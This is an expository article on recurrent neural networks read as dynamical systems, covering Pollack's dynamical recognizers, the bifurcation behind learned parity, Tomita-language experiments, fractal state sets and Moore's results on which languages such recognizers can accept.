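# Recurrent neural networks read as dynamical systems, from Pollack's recognizers to fixed-point analysis

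## Recurrent networks as maps applied to a state

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some numbers forward from each step to the next. Those numbers, the activations of its recurrent units, make up its state. At every step the network computes a new state from the old state and the item it has just read, so anything it retains about the sequence must be in the state. Engineers have used these networks for speech recognition, time-series prediction and industrial control. Researchers have trained very small ones on artificial languages of two or three symbols to find out what kind of machine the training produces.

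In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nets of idealized neurons that either fire or stay silent. As Forcada recounts in *Neural Networks* (2002), their model is what computer scientists now call a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Marvin Minsky later proved that for every such machine there is a neural net that simulates it. But the units of a trained network can usually take any value in an interval, so the network's states need not cluster around a finite number of points.

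Tino, Horne and Giles, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare two ways of explaining such a network. One is to treat the network as a state machine and look for the finite automaton that behaves the same way. The other is to treat it as a set of dynamical systems, one for each input symbol, and explain its behavior by where those systems move the state.

### One map for each symbol

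The simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, computes its next state from a weighted sum:

xₜ = g(W xₜ₋₁ + V uₜ + b)

Here x is the state, u is a vector representing the input symbol, W and V are weight matrices, and b is a vector of constants (the biases). The function g maps each component into a fixed range. It is usually the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which runs from 0 to 1, or the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1. A separate output layer computes the network's answer from the state.

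A second-order network multiplies state and input together before it adds anything up:

xᵢ(t) = g( Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ xⱼ(t−1) uₖ(t) + bᵢ )

Every weight now has three indices, one each for the unit it feeds, the unit it comes from and the input line. *Language Induction by Phase Transition in Dynamical Recognizers* interprets the same double sum another way: the old state determines a table of weights, which is then applied to the input.

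Both equations become simpler when the alphabet is finite. Suppose each symbol has its own input line, which is 1 when that symbol arrives and 0 otherwise. In the simple recurrent network, V uₜ is then one column of V, so symbol s turns state x into g(Wx + cₛ), where cₛ is that column plus the biases. The matrix W is the same for all symbols, and only the offset cₛ changes. In the second-order network, each symbol selects its own matrix Wₛ, and x becomes g(Wₛx + b). The network in Blair and Pollack's *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995) explicitly takes this form. It has one subnetwork for the symbol 0 and another for the symbol 1, each with its own biases, and a gate that sends the state through the subnetwork for the next symbol. With two recurrent units, the network has 17 adjustable parameters.

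Each symbol selects a function from states to states, called its input map. If a network reads 0s and 1s and its input maps are F₀ and F₁, then reading the string 011 from a starting state x₀ leaves it in the state F₁(F₁(F₀(x₀))). Each string thus corresponds to a composition of input maps, with the first symbol's map innermost. In *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, Pollack (1991) called such a network, together with a yes-or-no decision on its final state, a dynamical recognizer.

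### Where a repeated map leads

When a recurrent network reads a run of identical symbols, it applies the same map repeatedly, and dynamical systems theory already has terms for describing this.

A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged. It is an attractor if nearby states move towards it when the map is applied repeatedly, and a repeller if they move away. In two or more dimensions, a fixed point can also be a saddle point, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. A limit cycle is a set of states that the map cycles through in order, such as two states that alternate. Limit cycles can also attract or repel nearby states.

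The remaining possibility is chaos, in which the states stay within bounds but never settle into a repeating pattern, and small differences between starting states grow. Repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part has this effect. Two numbers that start a millionth apart no longer resemble each other after about twenty steps.

A recurrent network's map depends on its weights, so training changes the map. A small change in the weights usually shifts the map's attractors only slightly, but at a bifurcation it changes their number or type.

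### A single unit, worked through

One logistic unit that feeds back to itself is enough to show most of this. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, took a unit with self-weight 10 and bias −5. They held the input constant, which allowed them to fold it into the bias. The map is

h′ = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10h))

and its fixed points are the values of h for which h′ = h. One is easy to find. At h = 0.5 the exponent is zero, and the right-hand side is 1/2. Repetition finds another. Starting from 0.6, the unit goes to 0.731, 0.910, 0.984, 0.992 and 0.993, and there it stays. The map is symmetric about 0.5, so a start at 0.4 gives the mirror image: 0.269, 0.090, 0.016, 0.008, 0.007. The three fixed points are therefore about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993.

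The slope of the map at a fixed point determines whether that point attracts nearby states. If h is a small distance d from a fixed point, the next value is at a distance of roughly d times the size of the slope there, so a slope between −1 and 1 shrinks the distance and a steeper one enlarges it. For this unit, the slope at a fixed point is 10h(1 − h), which is 2.5 at the middle point and about 0.07 at the outer two. The middle point therefore repels, and the outer two attract strongly. The unit can store one bit because any state above 0.5 ends up near 0.993 and stays there, while any state below 0.5 ends up and stays near 0.007.

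That ability depends on the size of the weight. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyzed the same unit with a general self-weight H and bias −H/2. The map is steepest at 0.5, where its slope is H/4. Below H = 4 the map is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has one fixed point, here 0.5, and every state converges to it, so the unit loses its bit. The map bifurcates at H = 4. Above that value, 0.5 repels nearby states, and two attracting fixed points appear, one on each side, whose values sum to 1.

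Now flip the sign of the self-weight to −10. The bias has to change too, to +5; with the old bias the unit merely sinks to about 0.006 and stays there. The new map is one minus the old one:

h′ = 1 / (1 + exp(10h − 5))

From 0.6 the unit now goes to 0.269, 0.910, 0.016, 0.992, 0.007, and then alternates between 0.007 and 0.993. It has only one fixed point, at 0.5, where the slope is −2.5, because a falling curve crosses the line h′ = h only once. The two outer values now form an attracting limit cycle. Wiles and Elman mistakenly wrote that such a unit has "fixed points as before".

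With a weaker negative weight, the oscillation dies away. For self-weight −3 and bias 1.5, the slope at 0.5 is −0.75, and a state starting at 0.9 moves to 0.231, 0.691, 0.360, 0.603 and 0.423, approaching 0.5 from alternate sides. The oscillation switches from shrinking to growing when the slope passes −1. One such unit on constant input cannot behave chaotically, because its curve only rises or only falls.

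### Two dimensions: the Jacobian and its eigenvalues

With two units, each unit's next value depends on both present values, so the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, replaces the single slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which unit i's next value changes with unit j's present value. For logistic units at a fixed point, that entry is xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) times the weight from j to i. Linearization means replacing the map near the fixed point with this matrix.

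Most such matrices have directions, called eigenvectors, along which they only stretch or shrink a displacement. Each direction has a factor, its eigenvalue λ, and after n steps a small displacement along that direction has been multiplied by λⁿ. The state approaches the fixed point if the size of λ is below 1 and moves away if it is above 1. If λ is negative, the state switches sides of the fixed point at every step, as the single unit did. Eigenvalues can also be a pair of complex numbers, in which case the state circles the fixed point as it approaches or moves away.

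Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, give an example from a trained two-unit network. One of its input maps has a saddle point at about (0.05, 0.41), with eigenvalues −0.349 and −1.36. If the state starts 0.01 away from this fixed point along the first eigenvector, five applications of the linearized map shrink the displacement to about 0.00005. The same displacement along the second eigenvector grows to about 0.047. Both displacements switch sides at each step because the eigenvalues are negative, so after five steps they lie on the opposite side from where they began.

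Linearization is accurate only close to the fixed point. Suppose the unit with self-weight 10 starts at 0.6, which is 0.1 from the repeller. Multiplying by the slope of 2.5 at each step gives displacements of 0.25 and then 0.625, but the true ones are 0.231 and 0.410. The second estimate would put the unit at 1.125, a value it cannot take.

### When the symbols vary

Real strings mix symbols, so the network applies several maps to the state in changing order. Mathematicians call a finite set of maps used this way an iterated function system. If all the maps are contractions, the states settle on the same set from any starting point. The whole set is called the attractor, and the state keeps moving within it. The attractor is often a fractal, with the same pattern at ever smaller scales. For example, with the maps x/3 and x/3 + 2/3 on the interval from 0 to 1, the latest map determines whether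 the state lies in the left or right third, the one before it determines which part of that third, and so on. The middle third stays empty at every scale. In *Recurrent Networks*, Kolen used iterated function systems to explain why states form clusters in recurrent networks regardless of the particular model.

The maps in trained networks are often not contractions, and such maps let even a single unit compute parity. Let F₀ be the map with self-weight 10 and bias −5, and F₁ the map with self-weight −10 and bias 5. Together they form a second-order network with one recurrent unit, which applies F₀ when it reads a 0 and F₁ when it reads a 1. F₀ leaves 0.007 and 0.993 unchanged, and F₁ swaps them. If the unit starts at 0.007, it ends at 0.993 after a string with an odd number of 1s and at 0.007 after a string with an even number. Four parameters and a threshold at 0.5 therefore solve the parity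 problem for strings of every length.

A simple recurrent network with one unit cannot compute parity. Its self-weight is the same for both input symbols, so the curves that map its current state to its next state either both rise or both fall. Parity needs one curve that preserves the order of the two states and one that reverses it.

### Automata and classes of language

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet, a starting state, a transition table and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if reading the string from the starting state ends in an accepting state. The automaton for parity has two states, "even" and "odd". The symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged, 1 switches it, and "odd" is the accepting state.

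In this setting, a language is any set of strings, and the regular languages are those that finite automata recognize. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, describe them as the languages a device can recognize with memory that does not grow with string length.

The language aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, is not regular, because a finite automaton would need a different state for every possible number of a's. It belongs to the next class up, the context-free languages, which a finite automaton with a stack can recognize. For aⁿbⁿ, the machine adds a mark to the stack for each a and removes one for each b. This method fails on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, because checking the b's removes the marks needed to check the c's. That language is context-sensitive, and recognizing it takes a machine with a rewritable tape whose length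 is proportional to that of the input.

No finite sample of strings can show which class of language a network has learned. Wiles and colleagues point out that an automaton with 22 states accepts exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ with n from 0 to 10. The evidence has to come from strings longer than those in training, or from the mechanism inside the network.

Comparing mechanisms requires a definition of state that does not depend on how a device stores it. A functional state is a class of situations that give the same outputs for every possible future input. The parity unit has a continuum of activations but only two functional states, one for activations below its threshold of 0.5 and one for those above. Two activations that lead to different outputs on some future string belong to different functional states, however close they are. A network that recognizes aⁿbⁿ at every length has infinitely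 many functional states, so no division of its state space into finitely many regions can capture them all.

### The Tomita languages

Much of the work on small networks uses the same seven regular languages, which Masaru Tomita published in 1982. Tomita was testing a search method that randomly altered nine-state automata and kept the improvements. For each language he chose a short list of accepted and rejected strings, and Pollack later trained a neural network on those lists. Pollack thought the difficulty came more from the sparse lists than from the languages themselves. The languages are still used today. For example, *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) compares variants of attention-based models on languages 3 and 7.

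The table gives the size of the smallest automaton for each language and the number of strings in the language, out of the 2,047 strings of length 10 or less. The sizes come from Blair and Pollack, and the counts come from *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*.

| No. | Strings in the language | States in smallest automaton | Members up to length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
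| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | 1,103 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | number of 1s minus number of 0s divisible by 3 | 3 | 683 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any group may be empty) | 5 | 561 |

Published definitions vary slightly. The count of 652 for language 3 fits the definition in which an odd run of 1s rules out odd runs of 0s anywhere later in the string. If an odd run of 1s ruled out only an odd run of 0s directly after it, the count would be 716. The counts are very uneven, which affects how reported accuracies should be interpreted. For language 2, a network that rejected all of these strings would be right on 99.7 percent of them.

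### Two kinds of training signal

Pollack trained his networks on accept-or-reject labels. The training procedure compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights only after the network has read the whole string. This requires examples of strings outside the language, and it doesn't constrain which states the network passes through on the way to the right answer. Merrill and Tsilivis labeled every prefix of every string and used 100,000 training strings of length 100, whereas Tomita's lists have a couple of dozen strings at most.

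The alternative is to have the network predict the next symbol at every step. Training then requires only strings from the language, and every symbol provides an error signal. Perfect prediction is usually impossible. In a stream of aⁿbⁿ strings, for example, the first b of each string can't be predicted with certainty, so researchers score the network only on the symbols the language determines, which are the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string. For parity, this method provides no training signal unless the data mark where strings end, because either symbol can follow any prefix.

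## How a small weight change lets a network learn parity

Pollack asked how a neural network could come to recognize or generate a language. Grammar seems to require symbols and recursive rules, but a network only does arithmetic, with weights that change slowly during training. He approached the question using accept-or-reject labels, and his first test case was odd parity.

### The definition

Pollack modeled the dynamical recognizer on the finite automaton. It has four parts:

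- Z, a region of k-dimensional space that contains the possible states, with a precise starting state z(0)
- Σ, a finite alphabet
- Ω, a set of maps from Z to Z, one for each symbol
- G, a decision function that assigns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) to the final state

In the variant that Pollack built, G depends instead on the last symbol and the state just before it.

Pollack assumed that each map is linear or nearly so, and that G is as simple as a threshold. Without such limits, a single map could carry out any computation, so a recognizer could accept any language that a computer can, and we would learn nothing from its dynamics.

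Even linear maps can reproduce every finite automaton. Each of the automaton's k states gets its own coordinate, which is 1 when the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Each symbol's column of the transition table then becomes a matrix of 0s and 1s.

Simple maps can also recognize languages that finite automata cannot. Pollack's example recognizes balanced parentheses with a single number, which starts at 1. An opening parenthesis halves the number. A closing one doubles it, except that it changes 1 to 0. The recognizer accepts if the final number is above 0.75. Three unclosed parentheses leave the number at 1/8, and three closing ones bring it back to 1. A closing parenthesis without a partner changes the number to 0, where it stays. This recognizer has infinitely many functional states, one for each number of unclosed parentheses and one for failure.

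### A network that computes another network's weights

Pollack implemented the definition as a sequential cascaded network, which has two subnetworks. The function network takes the input symbol and computes the next state and the accept-or-reject output. The context network takes the old state and computes the function network's weights, so those weights change at every step.

In the parity experiment, the function network had one input line, a constant bias input and three output units, which makes six weights. The context network computed each of the six from two state values and a bias of its own, which makes 18 trainable weights. Two of the three output units fed back as the next state, and the third, the accept unit, gave the answer. (Pollack's 1990 account mentions only two output units, but these would need 12 trainable weights, and it too gives 18.)

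Multiplying the two subnetworks together gives the second-order equation of the previous section, which has a separate matrix for each symbol. Training can therefore give the map for 1 the negative slope that parity requires without also giving the map for 0 a negative slope.

The accept-or-reject labels give no targets for the two state units. One remedy is backpropagation through time, which traces the final error back through every step of the string. Pollack considered its record modest and went back only one step:

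1. Compare the accept unit's final output with the label, and use the last step to calculate the gradient for that unit's six weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight.
2. Calculate how the error would change if the state just before the last symbol were slightly different.
3. Treat the result as the error of the two state units, and calculate the gradient for their 12 weights from the second-to-last step.

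The procedure sums these gradients over all training strings before changing any weight. It leaves out the weights' influence at earlier steps.

### The parity run

The training set had 13 strings, seven to accept and six to reject, out of the 62 possible strings of one to five symbols. Its longest run of 1s was 111. Pollack expected the network to learn exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Applying it to the current state and each new symbol computes parity for strings of any length, provided the values are exactly 0 and 1. But training usually counts any output above 0.8 as a 1 and any below 0.2 as a 0, and a recurrent network feeds these inexact values back into itself.

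Pollack saved the weights after each epoch, or pass through the training set, for about 200 epochs. He then tested the saved networks on strings of only 1s, which he considered most likely to expose a fault because the correct answer changes with every symbol.

At first the network gave nearly the same output for all of these strings longer than one symbol. Between epochs 60 and 80 it got better at distinguishing short odd strings from short even ones. By epoch 84 it had separated the training strings, but it still failed on long ones. Its map for 1 had one attracting fixed point. As the runs of 1s grew longer, the outputs converged to about 0.6 whether the count was odd or even, so a threshold at 0.5 would have accepted every long run.

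At epoch 85 the fixed point gave way to a limit cycle of two states, one for odd counts and one for even. The two outputs were close at first, but a little more training separated them enough to fit a threshold between them. By the end of the run, the network classified strings much longer than those in training.

A run of 1s tests only one of the two input maps. The network must also keep its answer through a long run of 0s, so its map for 0 needs two attractors. Pollack's plots don't show that map.

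### The same change in a map with one variable

The transition is easier to follow in the map

x′ = −tanh(gx)

where g is a positive number. This is the oscillating logistic unit of the previous section, rescaled so that its values run from −1 to 1. A self-weight of −10 corresponds to g = 2.5, and −4 corresponds to g = 1.

With this map for the symbol 1 and tanh(gx) for the symbol 0, a single unit recognizes parity, like the one in the previous section. Let the state start at −1, and accept if it ends up positive. The sign of the state records the parity, and its size depends only on g and on the length of the string. For strings of 1s, the states are:

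| Number of 1s | State at g = 0.95 | State at g = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.740 | +0.782 |
| 2 | −0.606 | −0.676 |
| 3 | +0.520 | +0.610 |
| 5 | +0.409 | +0.533 |
| 10 | −0.266 | −0.447 |
| 20 | −0.141 | −0.394 |
| 50 | −0.029 | −0.372 |
| 100 | −0.002 | −0.371 |

The two versions behave alike on short strings. After 100 symbols, the states for odd and even counts are almost identical at g = 0.95 but still about 0.74 apart at g = 1.05.

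The slope of the map at its fixed point x = 0 is −g. At g = 0.95, each step shrinks the state by at least 5 percent, so it always approaches 0. At g = 1.05, the slope at 0 is steeper than −1, so small states grow, but tanh flattens out, so large states shrink. A state keeps the same size a from step to step when a = tanh(1.05a), which gives a of about 0.371. The slope at both +0.371 and −0.371 is about −0.91, so the cycle between them attracts nearby states.

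The cycle appears exactly when the slope at 0 passes −1, in what is called a flip, or period-doubling, bifurcation. Just past it, a is roughly the square root of 3(g − 1), so raising g from 1 to 1.01 already separates the two states to about ±0.17. This agrees with Pollack's plots, where a slight separation soon became a wide one. His network has two state units, so the equivalent event there is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian passing −1. Pollack did not calculate the eigenvalues, but a flip would produce this kind of small cycle around a formerly attracting fixed point.

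The one-variable map also suggests why training on short strings can push a network past the bifurcation. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 on the logistic scale correspond to ±0.6 in this map. To keep the state at least that far from zero after five symbols, g must be about 1.11 or more, and any such g separates odd from even at every length. Pollack's network, however, separated the training strings before the cycle appeared, because its accept unit had its own weights and could magnify a small difference between states.

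### What the experiment shows about induction

Pollack called this a "new and very interesting form of mechanical induction". His evidence was one training run of one small network, though Blair and Pollack later measured a transition of this kind in another network. The learning rule approximated ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The new observation was that one such step could change how the network treats arbitrarily long strings.

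In physics, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. The term fits Pollack's network if string length takes the place of the number of particles. The network's output for any single string is a smooth function of the weights, so a small enough weight change alters it only slightly. Only the limiting behavior for ever longer strings changes abruptly, from one value to two. The error on the training strings need not drop suddenly at that point, because none of them has more than five symbols.

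Pollack also wrote that before the transition the network was "in principle not capable" of the task. This is true if the outputs for odd and even strings must stay a fixed distance apart. But with unlimited precision and a threshold at exactly 0, the one-variable map classifies every string correctly even at g = 0.95, because the sign of the state is always right. The state's distance from the threshold shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, so any fixed amount of noise or rounding eventually exceeds it.

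His comparisons with evolution and human insight are weaker. In *Language Induction by Phase Transition in Dynamical Recognizers*, he described the similarity between a flash of insight and "punctuated" evolution as "much more than coincidence". He softened this to "may be related" in the longer 1991 article. That article cites an experiment in which people working on insight problems reported no progress until the solution appeared, but a similar pattern of progress doesn't establish a similar mechanism.

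### Bifurcations that disrupt training

The flip in Pollack's run was useful and changed the network's limiting outputs gradually, but other bifurcations change them suddenly. In a saddle-node bifurcation, an attracting fixed point meets a repelling one and both disappear. For example, when the logistic unit with self-weight 10 starts at 0 and has a bias of −3.20, it settles at about 0.098. With a bias of −3.18, that fixed point is gone and the unit ends up at 0.999.

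Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the error. Doya (1991), in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that this fails at saddle-node and some other bifurcations. Bifurcation points take up no volume in the space of possible weights, but Doya argued that a network has to cross one to acquire several attractors or a limit cycle, which most interesting tasks require. He warned that in the worst case, training never converges.

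Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), credit Doya's *Bifurcations in the learning of recurrent neural networks* (1992) with first pointing out that this can happen even in a network with one sigmoid unit. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the networks are linear within each of many regions of state space. They proved that the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimizes) grows without limit if a fixed point moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. They also proved that the gradient goes to zero if an attracting fixed point or cycle collides with the boundary between two regions and changes character or disappears. A flip in such a network always involves a boundary collision, so the gradient goes to zero there as well.

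Eisenmann and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that searches for all the fixed points and cycles of a ReLU network, and they used it to follow networks through training. In a two-parameter example, the loss jumped whenever training crossed a bifurcation curve. They then trained a network with 272 parameters on the recorded membrane voltage of a rodent neuron. After the network had learned to produce realistic voltage traces, a bifurcation made its states diverge towards minus infinity, and the loss rose sharply. A training method that partly replaces the network's states with states inferred from the data avoided some of these bifurcations. However, Eisenmann and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues that looked for a connection between bifurcations and jumps in performance and found none.

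Smooth units behave differently at a flip. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) analyzes gradient descent near five types of bifurcation, including the flip. When an eigenvalue is close to 1 or −1, disturbances die out slowly, so the effects of a weight change build up over many steps. In the one-variable map in the table above, raising g from 0.95 to 1.05 changes the size of the state by 0.04 after one symbol, 0.12 after five and 0.25 after twenty. This buildup may help explain why Pollack's network improved so quickly after the transition, although its short training strings limited the effect.

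Hazelden and Shea-Brown found that, in networks of 32 tanh units close to a flip, the weights affect the states mainly along one direction. Parts of a task that can't improve along that direction have to be learned later. They trained one network to send some starting states to two fixed points and others to a closed orbit. Near step 8,800, the loss for the fixed points dropped abruptly at a bifurcation, while the loss for the orbit rose. Rescaling the updates along three dominant directions removed the large swings in the loss, but rescaling along one did not. Hazelden and Shea-Brown caution that not every sudden change in loss comes from a bifurcation.

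The opposite problem, a long period without progress before a sudden improvement, can also come from a saddle-node bifurcation. In the example above with bias −3.18, the logistic unit takes 48 steps to pass 0.5 because the vanished fixed point leaves a slow point near 0.113, where the unit moves only about 0.001 per step. In *Ghost mechanism* (2025), Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues studied this effect in a continuous-time model with one variable κ, whose rate of change is r + κ². The model's task was to output 0 until time T and 1 afterwards.

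Starting from 0, κ lingers for a time proportional to 1/√r, so a delay ten times as long requires an r one hundred times smaller. The largest learning rate that still works therefore falls as the delay grows. If an update overshoots and makes r negative, two fixed points appear and κ never escapes. Training can then get stuck where the outputs are confident but wrong and the gradient is close to zero. Dinc and colleagues found that slow points also formed before abrupt improvements in larger networks. Training was more stable when the outputs were less confident, and also when the recurrent weight matrix could be adjusted in more independent directions.

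Researchers have found sudden reorganizations in other recurrent networks. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) reports training 100 networks of 40 units to add numbers after a delay. It divides their training into a search phase and a comprehension phase, with attracting regions of state space forming abruptly in between. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) traces both the creation of memories and catastrophic forgetting to bifurcations in Hopfield networks, which are designed to store memories as attractors. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) develops a statistical theory of how slow learning turns irregular activity into structured activity in large random networks.

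### Learning parity by merging states

Parity has also returned as a test case. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a simple recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to output the parity of the 1s it had read so far. The training set contained every string of up to 10 symbols, and the trained network remained accurate on strings of up to 10,000.

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network after each epoch instead of looking for fixed points. They recorded the network's state after each string, counted states within a small distance of each other as one, and used the network's maps to fill in the transitions. The small initial weights produced only a few distinct states. As training proceeded, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, which amounts to memorizing the training set. Once the training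 loss reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged to make the automaton finite, the error on longer strings fell suddenly at all lengths at once.

The memorizing network failed because it kept apart strings that should have shared a state. Pollack's network at epoch 84 failed for the opposite reason, because it sent long odd and even strings to the same state. A network that solves parity has to bring odd strings together and even strings together without mixing the two groups.

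Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings should lead to the same outputs whatever follows, and the network already gets one of them right. Because the output changes smoothly with the state, moving the other string's state closer to the first improves its prediction. To analyze this, they treated the two states and the maps from them to later outputs as quantities that gradient descent can adjust freely. For two strings with the same correct future outputs, the squared distance between their states tends towards

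D − cNS

or towards zero if this expression is negative. Here D is the initial squared distance and N is the number of continuations in the training data. S is the initial squared difference between the outputs divided by D, averaged over the continuations, and c is a ratio of learning speeds. The states merge completely only in the negative case. If the correct future outputs differ, the states stay apart.

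Three predictions follow, and the experiments supported them. The states of two strings should merge only if the strings have the same correct future outputs, which was true of all 103,460 pairs that merged. Merging should begin only above a certain string length, because small initial weights bring the states of longer strings closer together from the start. Merging should also require enough training data and small enough initial weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied these two quantities, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. They call this a phase transition too, but it is a difference between training setups, whereas Pollack's happened during one training run.

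Even a successful network kept far more states than the two parity needs, because some equivalent strings, especially short ones, never merged. A standard algorithm for minimizing automata reduced the result to the two-state parity machine. The theory covers only pairs of nearby states and leaves out noise and larger-scale interactions during training. Its predictions still held when van Rossem and Saxe replaced the ReLU units with tanh units, and when they replaced parity with tasks defined by randomly generated automata.

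## Fractal state sets and the test for finite-state behavior

After its bifurcation, the parity network had a pair of alternating states, one for each state of the parity automaton. Pollack expected the networks trained on the seven Tomita languages to have a cluster of network states for each automaton state. Some formed clusters. In others, the states spread over sets that showed more structure the more closely he looked, and it was unclear whether those networks were finite automata.

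### Training on Tomita's lists

The network was a larger version of the one for parity. Three units fed back as the state and a fourth gave the answer. The context network computed eight weights from the three state values and a bias, so it had 32 trainable weights. Training started from random weights between −0.5 and 0.5 and stopped when every output was on the right side of the usual thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2.

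In the first runs, training converged within several hundred epochs for five of the seven lists. List 6 took several restarts and thousands of epochs. Training did not converge for list 2, repetitions of 10, because the network kept accepting 110101010, which has an extra 1 at the front. Pollack fixed this by adding two shorter strings with the same fault, 110 and 11010, to the strings to be rejected.

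He later ran each list ten times from new random weights, for up to 1,000 epochs, with looser thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. The table lists his results beside the number of random mutations Tomita's search needed. The averages cover only the runs that converged.

| Language | Tomita's mutations | Pollack's average epochs | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 54 | 100% |
| 2 | 134 | 787 | 20% |
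| 3 | 2,052 | 213 | 70% |
| 4 | 442 | 251 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,768 | 637 | 80% |
| 6 | 277 | none | 0% |
| 7 | 206 | 595 | 50% |

The order of difficulty clearly differs between Tomita's results and the networks', even though mutations and epochs are not comparable units. Language 3 was the hardest for Tomita but fairly easy for the networks, while language 6 was easy for Tomita but the networks failed on it in all ten runs.

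None of the seven networks from the first runs matched the smallest automaton for its language. Even the network for language 1, which should reject any string containing a 0, accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. The automaton rejects such strings by entering a trap state at the first 0 and never leaving it. The networks generally failed to learn trap states. Tomita's search had an advantage because it started with a trap state that mutations could not alter.

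### Counting states at finer and finer scales

To find out what the networks had learned instead, Pollack wrote a program that started from the initial state and applied both input maps to every new state it reached. It divided the state space into cubes of side ε and counted the states in each cube as one. If a network's states fall in a few tight clusters, the number of distinct states levels off as ε shrinks, but for language 7 it kept growing.

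In plots of the states for all strings of up to 10 symbols, the networks for languages 1 and 4 had clumps, as Pollack had expected. Those for languages 2 and 5 had narrow "ravines", each of which could still be treated as one automaton state. For languages 3, 6 and 7, the states formed intricate sets with no such division. These sets reminded him of the fractals that iterated function systems produce. Without the sigmoid, his network is such a system with linear maps.

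He measured a correlation dimension of 1.4 for the language 7 set. In a set of dimension D, the number of pairs of points within distance r of each other is proportional to r raised to the power D. Reducing r tenfold leaves a tenth of the pairs if the points fill a line and a hundredth if they fill a surface. At dimension 1.4 it leaves about one in 25, so the set lies between a line and a surface. A finite set of states would have dimension 0.

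A fractal set of states does not prove that the language is non-regular, however. The earlier example used the maps x/3 and x/3 + 2/3, one for each symbol, and its states form a fractal of dimension 0.63. If the system accepts a string when the final state is above 0.5, the answer depends only on the last symbol, so a two-state automaton can recognize the same language. Fractal state sets also occur in untrained networks.

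### Brackets and the language-class hypothesis

Pollack's parenthesis recognizer does need infinitely many functional states. It halves its number for an opening bracket and doubles it modulo 2 for a closing one, so that 1 becomes 0. On the balanced string (()()) the state goes through

1 → 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.5 → 1

and the recognizer accepts. The string)( also has two brackets of each kind, but in an impossible order:

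1 → 0.5 → 1 → 0 → 0

The second closing bracket has no partner and sends the state to 0, where it stays.

Pollack used this example and the fractal plots to propose a hypothesis about language classes. As strings grow longer, the states approach an attractor, and the decision function cuts through it. The language is regular if the cut falls between separate limit points or cycles. It is context-free if the cut goes through a self-similar region, and context-sensitive if it goes through a chaotic one. He presented this as a set of theorems for others to prove or disprove.

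His own example fits the hypothesis only loosely. The possible states are 0 and the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They crowd together only near 0, and the threshold at 0.75 falls in the wide gap between 1/2 and 1. The language is non-regular because the doubling map brings each fraction above the threshold after a different number of closing brackets, so the maps matter as much as the position of the threshold.

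### What Moore proved

Moore (1998), in *Dynamical recognizers*, made the theory more rigorous, but classified recognizers by the formulas of their maps instead of by the shape of their attractors. His classes do not match the usual hierarchy of regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages.

Linear maps, which here may include added constants, recognize more than the regular languages. If each a adds 1 to a number and each b subtracts 1, the final number shows whether the string has at least as many a's as b's, which no finite automaton can check. Linear maps can also store a whole string as the digits of a number. After reading 1, 2, 3, the recognizer holds 0.321 if each new digit goes to the front, or 0.123 if each goes to the back. A marker then ends the stored string, each later symbol removes the leading digit, and the recognizer accepts if exactly 0 remains. The first version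 accepts a string followed by its reversal, which is a context-free language, while the second accepts a string followed by a copy of itself, which is not. Both store their strings on the same kind of self-similar set, so self-similarity alone does not distinguish the context-free languages. Moore conjectured, however, that linear maps cannot recognize balanced parentheses.

Piecewise-linear maps, which use different linear formulas in different regions, can recognize every context-free language that a deterministic machine with a stack can handle. The parenthesis recognizer is such a map because of its modulo step. But neither piecewise-linear maps nor polynomials of any degree can recognize some other context-free languages. Moore's argument uses strings that list some words and then give one more word, which must be on the list. After the list, the state has to determine the right answer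 for every possible last word. There are 32 binary words of length five, so there are more than four billion possible sets of them, and each set needs its own region of state space. As the words get longer, the number of sets grows far faster than the number of regions that such maps can create in a fixed number of dimensions. The same argument applies if the last word has to appear in reverse, which makes the language context-free.

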